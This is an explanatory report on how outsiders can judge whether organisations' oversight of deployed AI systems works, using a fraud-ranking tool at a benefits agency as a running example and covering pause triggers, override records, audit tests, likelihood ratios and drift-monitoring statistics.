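# Observable markers that AI oversight works in practice

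## What AI oversight is and what it consists of

AI oversight means checking AI systems and stepping in when something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, government agencies and the companies that build AI all say they do it. An organisation's oversight process consists of the people, rules and tools that let it check an AI system and change, stop or withdraw it. Some oversight happens case by case, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a patient. Much of the rest happens out of public view, in committee meetings, monthly reports and software change logs.

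The term "AI oversight" is used loosely, and researchers have only recently tried to define it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Noticing a mistake by chance does not count. Under this framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Outsiders can seldom measure this directly because they cannot count harms that never happened, but they can examine the record of decisions people make while overseeing a system.

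Suppose a national benefits agency receives 40,000 new claims a month and has enough staff to investigate 1,000 of them for fraud. It buys a tool that scores every claim and ranks each month's claims from most to least suspicious. Case handlers read the files for the top 1,000 and decide whether to investigate each one. At the end of an investigation, they decide whether the claimant gets the money.

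### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In its usage, control acts before or during the system's operation and directly limits what the system does. Oversight either happens at the level of policy and governance or comes after the fact, and it mostly serves to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. At the benefits agency, a software lock that keeps the tool from stopping a payment by itself is control, while a monthly review of past investigations and a claimant's right to appeal to a human official are oversight.

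Oversight that aims to prevent harm must include some form of control. Suppose scores jump for claimants in one city and trigger an automatic alarm. The alarm protects nobody unless someone who receives it is able and authorized to switch the ranking off, or at least remove that city from it.

Case handlers are harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood discuss a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end, which can be described as a machine plus a person who oversees it, or as a single system that includes a person. Either description can be right. Management should choose between them and record the choice, because it determines what the person is there to do. If the agency counts its case handlers as control, they need the time and authority to reject the tool's results. If their real job is to approve a result the software has already determined, their presence is, in Manheim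 and Homewood's word, a "veneer".

Reviewers' understanding also limits oversight. A second reviewer may well catch an error that the first missed through tiredness or haste. But Manheim and Homewood argue that further review will not help if nobody at the agency knows what sort of failure to look for.

The paper groups oversight and control under the name "supervision". In ordinary speech "oversight" covers both, and an agency that claims to oversee its tool is normally claiming that it monitors the tool and can intervene.

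### Who builds, who uses, and what EU law requires

The agency in the example did not write the software. EU law calls the company that did the provider, and the agency the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The agency would be both if it had commissioned the tool and run it under its own name. As a deployer, it can stop using the tool immediately, but it probably cannot retrain it, and it may depend on the provider for test results and some of the logs. If the provider built the tool on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that third organisation can alter the underlying model but has no part in handling claims.

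The main law is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: unacceptable (nine banned practices, including social scoring), high, limited, and minimal or none. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and public benefits. Both providers and deployers of high-risk systems have duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers' duties include assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, suspending its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keeping its logs, and telling people when it is used in decisions about them. None of these duties applies yet. They were due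 to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard by the time of the update, on quality management.

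### One system from proposal to withdrawal

The benefits tool starts as a proposal. The head of the fraud unit writes down what the tool will do, which data it will read, and what happens to a claim that the tool ranks near the top. She is proposing a use case, which means one AI system serving one purpose in one setting. Using identical software to sort applications for housing aid would be a separate use case and would need its own approval. The agency's AI office then adds the use case to its inventory, which lists the owner, risk level and lifecycle stage of each of the agency's AI use cases. These steps leave a dated proposal and a new inventory entry as evidence. A use case that is never entered, perhaps because the feature arrived unannounced in a software update, may well miss every later step.

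Somebody outside the fraud unit should then rate the system's risk. EU law leaves this person little discretion. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications showing signs of fraud for a human case handler to take over. The Commission rates this system high-risk, even though a human makes the final decision, because a flag determines which applications face further scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. A system that only tells staff which office should assess an application falls outside the high-risk category. One that translates applications from a foreign language falls within it but gets an exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

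Even with these lines, a proposal that described the fraud ranking as "routing of claims" might get a lower rating for the same tool, so the rating form should record the reasons as well as the result. Some of the lines may also change. The Commission published its guidelines on high-risk systems as drafts on 19 May 2026, with a consultation open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

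A committee or senior official can approve the system, reject it, or approve it with conditions. The committee might ask for a trial on last year's claims, where the agency already knows which were fraudulent, and for a comparison of error rates across groups of claimants. The signed minutes, the conditions and the trial results are evidence of this review. An organisation chart that includes AI governance is a poor substitute for these records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists what counts as evidence: a named reviewer, decision authority, an intervention trigger, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

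A trigger is a written condition that, when met, requires a named person to act. For example, the committee's trigger might require the head of the fraud unit to suspend the ranking if fewer than 20% of investigations find an irregularity two months in a row.

Once the tool is in daily use, case handlers make the decisions. An override is a human decision that rejects or changes what the AI system recommended. Here the tool recommends investigating the top 1,000 claims, so a handler overrides it by reading a file and striking that claim off the list, or by opening an investigation into a claim ranked near the bottom. An investigation that finds nothing is not an override, because the handler followed a recommendation that turned out to be wrong. If an agency records both struck-off claims and investigations that found nothing as "no fraud", it cannot later tell whether its staff corrected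 the tool's mistakes or discovered them only after investigating the claimants. A usable record gives the claim, the score, the handler's decision, the reason and the time.

Almost nobody looks at the other 39,000 claims, so fraud that the tool missed goes undetected unless the agency also investigates a random sample of low-ranked claims.

Monitoring goes on alongside this work, and Gaube and colleagues divide it into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, and the agency's case handlers do it. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many cases, which the agency's data team or the vendor's engineers do. Compliance oversight involves enforcing the law and the contract. A handler who sees 30 files a week may notice nothing odd, while the data team, which sees 40,000 scores a month, can see the tool getting worse.

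One common reason for such a decline is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in their relation to the right answer, that can make its outputs worse. The inputs change if, for example, the agency redesigns its online form and half the applicants now leave the field for household size blank. The right answers can also change while the forms look the same, as when parliament alters the rules on part-time earnings and a pattern of income that used to suggest fraud becomes legal. Monitoring produces monthly reports and alarm messages, but these are of little use without a record of who read them and what that person did next.

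Suppose the share of investigations that find something drops from 30% to 14% and stays there for a second month. The trigger applies, and the head of the unit orders a pause, which suspends use of the tool until stated conditions are met. In the meantime, handlers pick claims by the old method. The vendor retrains the tool's model on newer claims. Retraining can fix one fault and introduce another, so the new version needs its own trial and approval before the ranking resumes. A careful agency ends up with a pause order showing the date and time, two version numbers, test results for each version, and a signed decision to restart.

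Changing the tool can also have legal consequences under the EU's amendment. If the agency puts the tool into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. Tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether retraining counts as a significant design change can be a matter of judgment, and the answer could bring the agency's duties forward by more than two years. An agency that wants to delay those duties therefore has a reason to call retraining routine maintenance.

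If the retrained tool does no better than a random draw of claims, the committee should retire the use case. Retirement means ending it permanently rather than pausing it, renaming it or moving it to a lower risk category. (The AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market.) The committee's decision should give the reason, and the inventory should show the use case as ended. The system's logs provide a check that doesn't depend on paperwork, since they should contain no new scores after the closing date.

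### Four markers

An outsider cannot watch the agency's case handlers work for a year, but can judge whether its oversight is real by looking for markers. These are observable traces that are more likely to exist if oversight is working than if it is not. None of them is proof, since an organisation can write an excellent rule and never follow it. The first marker is written criteria for pausing or retraining a system, which commit the organisation in advance to acting on bad results. The second is central records of overrides and review decisions, which show how often reviewers across the organisation disagreed with the system and what happened as a result. The third is the retirement of AI uses that perform badly, a sign that poor results have consequences. The fourth is audit readiness, the ability to produce complete, dated evidence of past decisions and checks when an examiner asks for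 it.

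## When a sign counts as evidence that oversight works

When an organisation says its AI oversight works, it may mean that a control exists, that people carry it out, or that it reduces harm. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence that a control exists as evidence that it reduces harm.

For example, the benefits agency's rule is to suspend the ranking when too small a percentage of investigations find an irregularity. The rule exists as soon as the committee signs it. It operates if somebody works out the percentage every month and the head of the fraud unit suspends the ranking when the figure stays too low. It reduces harm if fewer honest claimants then face an investigation or a late payment. The rule could exist for years without anyone working out the percentage. The head of the unit could also follow it exactly, but case handlers could then return to an older method that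 picks out just as many honest people.

Rules and activities are easier to count than harm avoided. For groups of organisations that build and use AI together, Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, propose measuring the share of partners that have endorsed a common ethics charter (the target is about 100%), the share of staff with ethics training (above 90%), and the share of high-impact projects that get an ethics review before launch (100%). The first figure shows that a charter exists, and the other two show activity. A committee that approved every project after a five-minute review would still score 100% on the third. Torkestani and Mansouri also treat a low number of reported breaches, all of them resolved, as a sign of strong compliance, but an organisation whose staff are afraid to report anything would also have few reports. They have no pilot data, so they cannot yet show that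 organisations with good scores cause less harm.

### How auditors and prosecutors test controls

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard for auditing the controls behind a company's accounts, *AS 2201*, has auditors test a control in two ways. For design effectiveness, auditors check whether the control would prevent or detect serious errors if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as written. For operating effectiveness, they check whether people do carry it out as designed and have that competence and authority. A control can exist and still fail the design test, as the agency's trigger would if the head of the fraud unit had no power to switch the ranking off.

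The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which means carrying it out again. Asking staff is never enough alone. At the benefits agency, an auditor could ask a case handler whether she reads each file, sit beside her for a morning, or go through her notes. To re-perform the control, a second qualified person would judge the same files without seeing her decisions, and the auditor would compare the two sets. Testing over a longer period also gives more evidence, partly because few people can keep up a pretence of careful review for a year.

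An auditor can't conclude that harm fell from finding that a control operates, or that the controls are sound from a clean history. The PCAOB has auditors judge a weakness by whether the controls could miss an error and how large that error might be, even if none has occurred.

US prosecutors ask similar questions when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists three: is the company's compliance programme well designed, does it have the resources and power to function, and does it work in practice? A programme that fails the last two tests may be what the department calls a "paper program". One of the more revealing follow-up questions is whether compliance concerns have ever led the company to stop or change a deal.

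The September 2024 revision of the document added questions about AI. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, the questions followed an instruction from Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, to assess the risks of disruptive technology. Prosecutors can now ask what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI, and how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. The benefits agency could answer the second question with the number of days between the first bad monthly figure and the pause.

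On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The memo supplements the 2024 document and creates no legal duties. According to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the department cautions that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not establish effectiveness by themselves.

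Both documents also warn prosecutors that misconduct alone does not prove a programme was ineffective. If a company's own programme caught the misconduct in time to put it right, the Department of Justice treats that as a strong sign that the programme was working. The same caution applies to AI. If one benefits agency reports 300 wrongly flagged claims and another reports none, the second may not have checked for errors.

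### How much a marker should change an outsider's estimate

Markers can be compared by their likelihood ratios. A marker's likelihood ratio is the probability of finding it where oversight works, divided by the probability of finding it where oversight fails. "Works" here means that people carry out a well-designed control. A marker with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both cases, so finding it provides no evidence either way. The further the ratio is above 1, the more finding the marker should raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that oversight works.

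Suppose, using illustrative figures, that 100 organisations have working oversight and 100 have failing oversight. If 95 of the working ones and 80 of the failing ones have a written AI policy, finding a policy raises the probability that an organisation's oversight works from 50% to 54% (95 of 175). If 60 of the working ones and 10 of the failing ones have a dated record of pausing a system, finding that record raises the probability from 50% to 86% (60 of 70). The likelihood ratios are about 1.2 for the policy and 6 for the pause record.

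The same ratios serve for any starting point:

odds after finding the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

An outsider who initially gives oversight a 20% chance of working (odds of 1 to 4) would raise that estimate to 60% (odds of 6 to 4) after seeing the pause record. The policy alone would raise it only to 23%.

A missing marker is also evidence. Only 5 organisations where oversight works lack a policy, compared with 20 where it fails, so a missing policy lowers the probability that oversight works from 50% to 20%. A missing pause record lowers it less, to 31%, because some well-run systems never give anyone cause to pause them. Asking for a policy is therefore worthwhile, mostly because the absence of one would be alarming.

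Outsiders who find several markers should not multiply the ratios as if the markers were independent. If every organisation with a pause record also has a policy, then finding the policy as well leaves the estimate at 86%. Similarly, three documents that one compliance officer wrote in the same week are not much stronger evidence than one.

Outsiders rarely know the true percentages, but they can ask how hard a trace would be to produce if nobody were doing the oversight. The burden of producing a trace makes it better evidence only if that burden is heavier for someone faking oversight than for someone doing it. Pausing the fraud tool, for example, means weeks of slower work and an awkward conversation with the minister's office, which a manager who is only pretending to oversee the tool has good reason to avoid. An expensive certificate is weaker evidence if a failing programme can buy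 one as easily as a working one.

Dates help because they let an outsider check the order of events. A trigger should predate the pause it caused, and the scores in the system's logs should stop on the date of the pause order. A convincing account of a decision is easy to write once the outcome is known, but making it agree with records from the time is much harder, especially if somebody else holds them. The agency can rewrite its own minutes more easily than the vendor's logs or the letters it sent to claimants.

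### Traces of working and failing oversight

Anyone who relies on markers assumes that working oversight leaves traces, that failing oversight does not leave the same traces, that outsiders can read them, and that the process behind them reduces harm. Each of these assumptions can be disputed.

Some good oversight leaves few records. For example, an experienced case handler might notice an odd score and phone the data team, who fix a broken form field that afternoon. The PCAOB accepts that some controls, such as management's operating style, may leave no documents, and that smaller companies keep less formal records. Auditors can then rely more on observation and re-performance. A missing record should therefore count for less against a four-person charity than against a national agency. It is difficult to stop a system in a large organisation without leaving traces, because the vendor needs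 an instruction, the handlers need a different list of claims, and the scores stop appearing in the logs.

It is harder to show that failing oversight looks any different. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, and it "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". In an example close to AI governance, organisations adopted safety and pollution programmes once these had become public issues with their own professions and laws. But following official procedures often makes work less efficient, so organisations let their actual work depart from the procedures and avoid inspecting it closely enough to expose the gap. Sociologists call this decoupling. The paper is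 a theoretical argument that draws on earlier studies, and it contains no estimate of how common decoupling is. It gives a reason to expect that most failing programmes will have a policy, as in the example above.

As a practice spreads, it becomes weaker evidence that oversight works. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes how an expectation becomes more entrenched as more organisations conform to it. Once nearly every organisation has an AI policy, an outsider learns almost nothing about an organisation's oversight from the fact that it has one.

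Audits can suffer from the same problem. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own control systems instead of the work those systems are meant to govern. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. An AI auditor who confirms that the committee met every month but never opens a claimant's file is checking the controls instead of the work.

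Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target", is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Suppose regulators begin to reward pause records. Managers of failing programmes learn to suspend some minor tool for an afternoon and file the paperwork, and the share of failing programmes with a record climbs from 10% to 50%. A record now raises the probability that oversight works to 55% instead of 86%, about as much as the policy document did. Other markers can become less reliable in similar ways. Two teams with equal override rates may have read their files with very different care, and an organisation can reclassify a bad tool that it should have retired.

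*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* (2026), an opinion post on a European Commission forum, argues that people cannot keep pace with AI systems, so human sign-off has become ceremonial, and that automated governance tools now produce clean reports that nobody checks against reality. Its main evidence is that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed briefs with citations that an AI had made up. One firm's failure cannot show that all review fails. But the post is right that a signature is weak evidence, and one of its examples suggests that the time available for each case is better evidence. It imagines a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. If the shift lasts eight hours, that leaves about 29 seconds for each reading, which an outsider can work out from the rota and the system's logs without trusting the signature.

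Only some traces differ between working and failing oversight, and those differences can disappear. Faking a record takes more work when it is checked against another that different people keep for a different purpose. It also helps if the organisation does not know in advance which records an outsider will ask for.

### Reading the traces

An organisation usually controls much of what outsiders see. Suppose the 60% and 10% chances of finding a pause record apply independently to each of an organisation's 20 use cases. If the organisation chooses which record to show, seeing one raises the probability that its oversight works from 50% to only 53%, because a failing organisation has an 88% chance of having at least one record and a working one almost certainly does. If the outsider picks a use case at random and finds a pause record there, the probability rises to 86%, as before.

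This is one reason auditors choose for themselves which controls to test. The PCAOB also requires them to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict the tests. It recommends walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. An auditor at the benefits agency could follow a claim the same way, from its score to the final payment.

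Sometimes there are no records to follow. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, gives the example of an AI agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight while no employee is at work. Under the Justice Department's December 2026 memo, prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and decided, and of what the system did. They can also ask whether independent staff could rebuild an agent's actions across several systems. The memo specifically covers zero data retention, in which the AI model's provider does not store prompts and outputs. Prosecutors are to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company may have chosen it to comply with privacy law, so missing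 logs do not prove concealment, though they do leave an outsider with less evidence.

Even a complete record can be ambiguous, because a pause in using the tool may mean that the staff are alert, that the tool works very badly, or both. An outsider also needs to see the rule for pausing, the figure that triggered it, and the decision to restart.

### From process to harm

People can carry out oversight faithfully and still do no good. Gaube and colleagues point out that human overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. For example, a case handler who tends to strike off claims from people with familiar surnames will leave a full set of override records, each with a date and a plausible reason.

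Comparing outcomes might show whether her work helps, which markers cannot do. The agency could investigate a random sample of the claims handlers struck off. If fraud is as common among those claims as among the ones they kept, the handlers' review is not separating honest claimants from dishonest ones.

Markers are better at ruling out an effect than at confirming one. A pause rule that nobody follows will not protect many claimants, so evidence that a control does not operate is usually evidence that it does not reduce harm. The PCAOB also notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. If the share of successful investigations stayed at 14% for six months and the ranking kept running, the trigger failed when it was needed, and a year of punctual monthly reports does little to offset that. The PCAOB accepts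 that a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time, so a smaller lapse, such as one late report, does not necessarily mean that the control is ineffective.

### What record-keeping costs

Keeping records takes time, often from the people whose judgment the organisation most needs. Suppose the agency's handlers spend half an hour on each of their 1,000 files a month, or 500 hours in all. A form that takes six minutes per file uses 100 of those hours. Unless the agency hires more people, the handlers must read fewer files or read them faster, so oversight gets worse even though there is better evidence of it.

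This is a serious objection to recording everything in equal detail. The PCAOB tells auditors to gather more evidence where the risk is greater, and does not require them to test redundant controls. The Department of Justice likewise takes a company's size into account. An agency could reasonably keep much less detailed records for a tool that translates application forms than for one that picks people to investigate for fraud.

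The objection is weaker for records that the work produces anyway. Software can store the claim number, score, decision and time automatically, so the handler only has to supply the reason. Asking for reasons only when a handler overrides the tool would make agreeing quicker than disagreeing, which gives a tired handler an incentive to agree. The agency could instead ask for a one-click reason on every decision and a full note on a random tenth of them, whether or not the handler agreed with the tool. The full notes would then take 10 hours a month instead of 100. However, in nine out of ten appeals, the file would hold only the one-click reason.

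## Written criteria for pausing or retraining a deployed system

Many AI policies promise that "performance will be monitored". An organisation can keep that promise by having an analyst open a dashboard once a quarter, even if nobody responds to what it shows. A trigger is more demanding because it requires somebody to act on a bad result. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, calls monitoring "useless" without a plan for reacting to the results.

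### The parts of a trigger

The benefits agency's one-sentence trigger for suspending the fraud ranking leaves a reluctant manager ways around it. She could point out that only nine investigations ended in August, or agree to suspend the ranking and do so in November. A fuller version would read like this:

> On the third working day of each month, the data team calculates the share of investigations closed in the previous month that found an irregularity. If the share is below 20% for two months in a row, with at least 200 investigations closed in each, the head of the fraud unit or, in her absence, her deputy suspends the ranking within two working days. The ranking resumes when the AI office has recorded the cause and the committee has approved a trial in which at least 25% of the top-ranked claims proved irregular.

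This rule uses the share of investigations that find an irregularity, with a limit of 20%, measured over two months with a minimum sample of 200. It also specifies a decision-maker, an action, a deadline and the conditions for resuming.

The measure needs a precise definition of an irregularity. If investigators may count a misspelled street name as one, the share will stay above 20% however poor the ranking gets. The minimum sample stops the agency from reacting to a handful of cases, but it also means the trigger can never fire if the unit closes only 190 investigations a month. The agency could fix this by combining months until they total 200 investigations.

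Choosing who can order a pause is awkward because the head of the fraud unit knows the work best but also proposed the tool. US bank regulators describe a useful standard in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026): the people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The agency could let the head of the data team order the pause and let the fraud unit argue for lifting it.

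Conditions for resuming are easy to forget. Without them, a pause tends to end when people tire of the old method, whether or not anyone has found the fault.

Some triggers don't require statistics. If the tool stops a payment even once without a human decision, that is enough reason to switch it off.

### Retraining, restoring, restricting or pausing

Performance can fall for several reasons, and retraining fixes only some of them. Suppose the fraud tool reads each claimant's income from a file that the tax office sends every night. If the file starts giving amounts in cents, every claimant appears to earn a hundred times as much. The ranking becomes nearly useless and the trigger fires. If the vendor retrains the model on recent claims, it learns from corrupted incomes. The retrained model may perform well until somebody repairs the file and the incomes change again.

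The model needs no change, so the agency should instead stop using the ranking, repair the file, and rescore the claims that arrived while the file was broken. It should also review the investigations it opened in that period.

To separate a data fault from other causes, the data team can first run a stored set of old claims through the live system. If the new scores differ from the original ones, somebody has changed the model or the software around it. If the scores match, the team can compare the data the tool received for some recent claims with the original documents, which would expose the income error. If the data matches too, and investigators are still judging cases by the same standard, conditions have probably changed and retraining makes sense.

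*Continuous validation* describes two ways to retrain. An incremental update trains the existing model further on new data, which is quick but risks "catastrophic forgetting", where the model loses skills it learned earlier. Full retraining builds the model again from old and new data, or from new data alone if conditions have changed a lot. It costs more but avoids carrying over biases built up over earlier updates. Many organisations do both, with a full retraining every month or year and incremental updates in between.

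Some software can start retraining automatically when a monitoring alarm goes off. This is convenient for handling ordinary drift, but it is dangerous if a broken file set off the alarm, because nobody has to look for the cause before the model changes. The chapter recommends keeping records of every version so that staff can trace what changed and return to an earlier version if necessary.

Restoring an earlier version is usually the best response when the trouble began with an update. It won't help much if the law on part-time earnings has changed, since the earlier version was trained on even older claims. The vendor must also have kept that version.

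Restricting use makes sense when a fault affects only some cases. If the scores are wrong for claimants in one city, the agency can take that city out of the ranking and keep the rest. It could also filter out the kinds of input that cause errors.

A pause is the safer choice when nobody knows the cause and the errors do serious damage. But the old method makes mistakes too. If it finds an irregularity in only 12% of investigations, pausing a tool whose rate has fallen to 14% would put slightly more honest claimants under investigation. The agency should therefore measure how well the old method performs before setting a limit for pausing the tool, rather than copy a limit from another organisation.

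### Setting a limit with a known false-alarm rate

Error rates go up and down by chance, so a limit close to the normal rate will cause false alarms. The physicist Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in the 1920s to deal with this problem in factories. The chart plots a measure over time with a control limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal level. Readings beyond the limit are rare unless something has changed.

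Suppose the agency has a second tool that reads the income figure on scanned payslips. It reads about 10,000 a week, and staff check a random 400 of them against the originals. In the tool's trial, 5% of readings were wrong. If *p* is that baseline error rate and *n* the number of checked cases, then

control limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.083

The agency investigates whenever more than 8.3% of a week's checked readings are wrong, which means 34 or more errors out of 400. If the true error rate stays at 5%, the normal approximation gives a false alarm about once in 741 weeks, or 14 years. (Exact binomial probabilities make it closer to nine years, because error counts are slightly skewed, but they hardly change the detection times below.)

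If the true rate jumps to 8%, the checked sample will exceed the limit in about 42% of weeks, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.42, or about 2.4 weeks. If the rate rises only to 6%, the sample will exceed the limit in about 2.8% of weeks, and the average wait is about 36 weeks.

A small fault can do more damage than a large one before anyone notices it. At 10,000 payslips a week, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% adds 300 wrong readings a week, or about 720 before the alarm. A rise to 6% adds only 100 a week, but about 3,600 before the alarm, because it takes much longer to detect.

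The sample size matters as much as the limit. With 50 checked cases a week instead of 400, the three-standard-deviation limit rises to 14.2%, and a jump to 8% takes around 20 weeks to detect. If the agency kept the 8.3% limit with only 50 cases, it would get a false alarm about one week in ten. With 40,000 checked cases, the limit would be 5.3%, and staff would be investigating changes too small to matter.

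A control limit also can't show whether a system is good enough to use. A tool that gets 30% of payslips wrong every week is stable and can stay within its control limits. The 20% limit in the fraud trigger is a tolerance limit, which marks the point where the committee no longer thinks the ranking is worth using. An organisation needs both kinds of limit, and setting the tolerance limit requires a judgment about harm that can't be made from statistics alone.

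### Catching small rises sooner

The weekly limit treats each week separately, so ten slightly bad weeks in a row count for no more than one. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses until they become large enough to act on. For the payslip tool, the rule could be

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − 22)

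At a 5% error rate, the tool makes about 20 errors in 400 checked cases, and at 6% it makes about 24. The reference value of 22 is halfway between them. The running total adds each week's errors minus 22, so it tends to fall by 2 in a normal week, though it can't go below zero. If the error rate rises to 6%, the total grows by about 2 a week. With an alarm threshold of 22, the average wait for an alarm is then about 11 weeks instead of 36.

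The table compares this chart with the weekly limit and with a more sensitive version with a threshold of 12. The figures are approximate averages, and the detection times assume the running total starts at zero.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 6% | Delay after a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly limit of 8.3% | 14 years | 36 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 22 | 13 years | 11 weeks | just under 3 weeks |
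| Cumulative sum, threshold 12 | 1.5 years | 6 weeks | just under 2 weeks |

The first cumulative chart detects the small rise much sooner with almost no increase in false alarms, but it detects the large one a little later. Running it together with the weekly limit covers both cases. Lowering the threshold to 12 saves another five weeks, or about 500 wrong readings, but increases false alarms from one every 13 years to one about every year and a half.

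Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the required action. One false alarm every 18 months is acceptable if an analyst has to spend two days checking the scanner and the recent software updates, but not if 10,000 payslips a week have to go back to human typists. A sensible organisation might therefore use a sensitive limit to start an investigation and require stronger evidence to order a pause.

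### When the right answers come late

Staff can check a payslip in a minute, but a fraud investigation may take months, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Delays in getting these correct answers, which statisticians call outcome labels, can make a trigger for pausing or retraining misleading as well as slow.

The fuller fraud trigger has this weakness because it counts investigations by the month they close. If staff spend June clearing a backlog of easy cases in which the claimant had an innocent explanation, the share of investigations that find an irregularity will fall that month even though the ranking hasn't changed. It is better to group claims by the month the tool ranked them and compare each group at the same age. For example, the agency could measure the share of investigations from each month's ranking that had found an irregularity 90 days later.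 This comparison is fairer, but it delays each result by three months.

When labels are missing, reviewers need to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose 200 investigations from March should have ended by now, but only 150 have, and 45 of those (30%) found an irregularity. If none of the other 50 finds one, the true share is 22.5%, and if all of them do, it is 47.5%, so the share is above the 20% limit in either case. But if only 100 had ended, with 30 irregularities, the share could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, and nobody could say whether the condition had been met. The trigger should cover this situation too, so that a unit can't delay a bad result by finishing its investigations slowly. It could perhaps require a pause or an extra sample when more than a quarter of the outcomes are overdue.

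While they wait for labels, organisations can watch the inputs. The population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores, measures how far the mix of cases has moved from a reference period. The analyst divides cases into categories and calculates

PSI = the sum over all categories of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where *e* is a category's share of cases in the reference period, *a* is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose 5% of applicants used to leave household size blank and 15% do now. With two categories, blank and filled in, the PSI is 0.10 × ln(0.15/0.05) + (−0.10) × ln(0.85/0.95), or about 0.12. If half the applicants left it blank, the PSI would be about 1.3.

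By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift. These cut-offs work badly with small samples. If an analyst compares two groups of 200 cases across ten categories, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. The PSI also can't be calculated if a category is empty in one of the groups, so analysts usually merge small categories.

A high PSI is a good reason to check some cases early, but a poor reason to pause a system without that check, because it doesn't show that the tool is making more mistakes. The agency may have started serving a new region where the tool works well. A low PSI doesn't rule out problems either, because the index can't detect when the right answer for a given kind of case has changed.

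### What US bank regulators ask for

American banks have had written guidance on these questions for longer than most organisations. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve guidance quoted above, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

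SR 26-2 leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds for a model. When results persistently fall outside them, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". In the earlier SR 11-7, the regulators wrote that such changes were warranted. Neither text set an error rate at which a bank must act. For a model that deteriorates in use, SR 26-2 lists redevelopment, adjustment and overlays (corrections added to a model's output), but not suspension.

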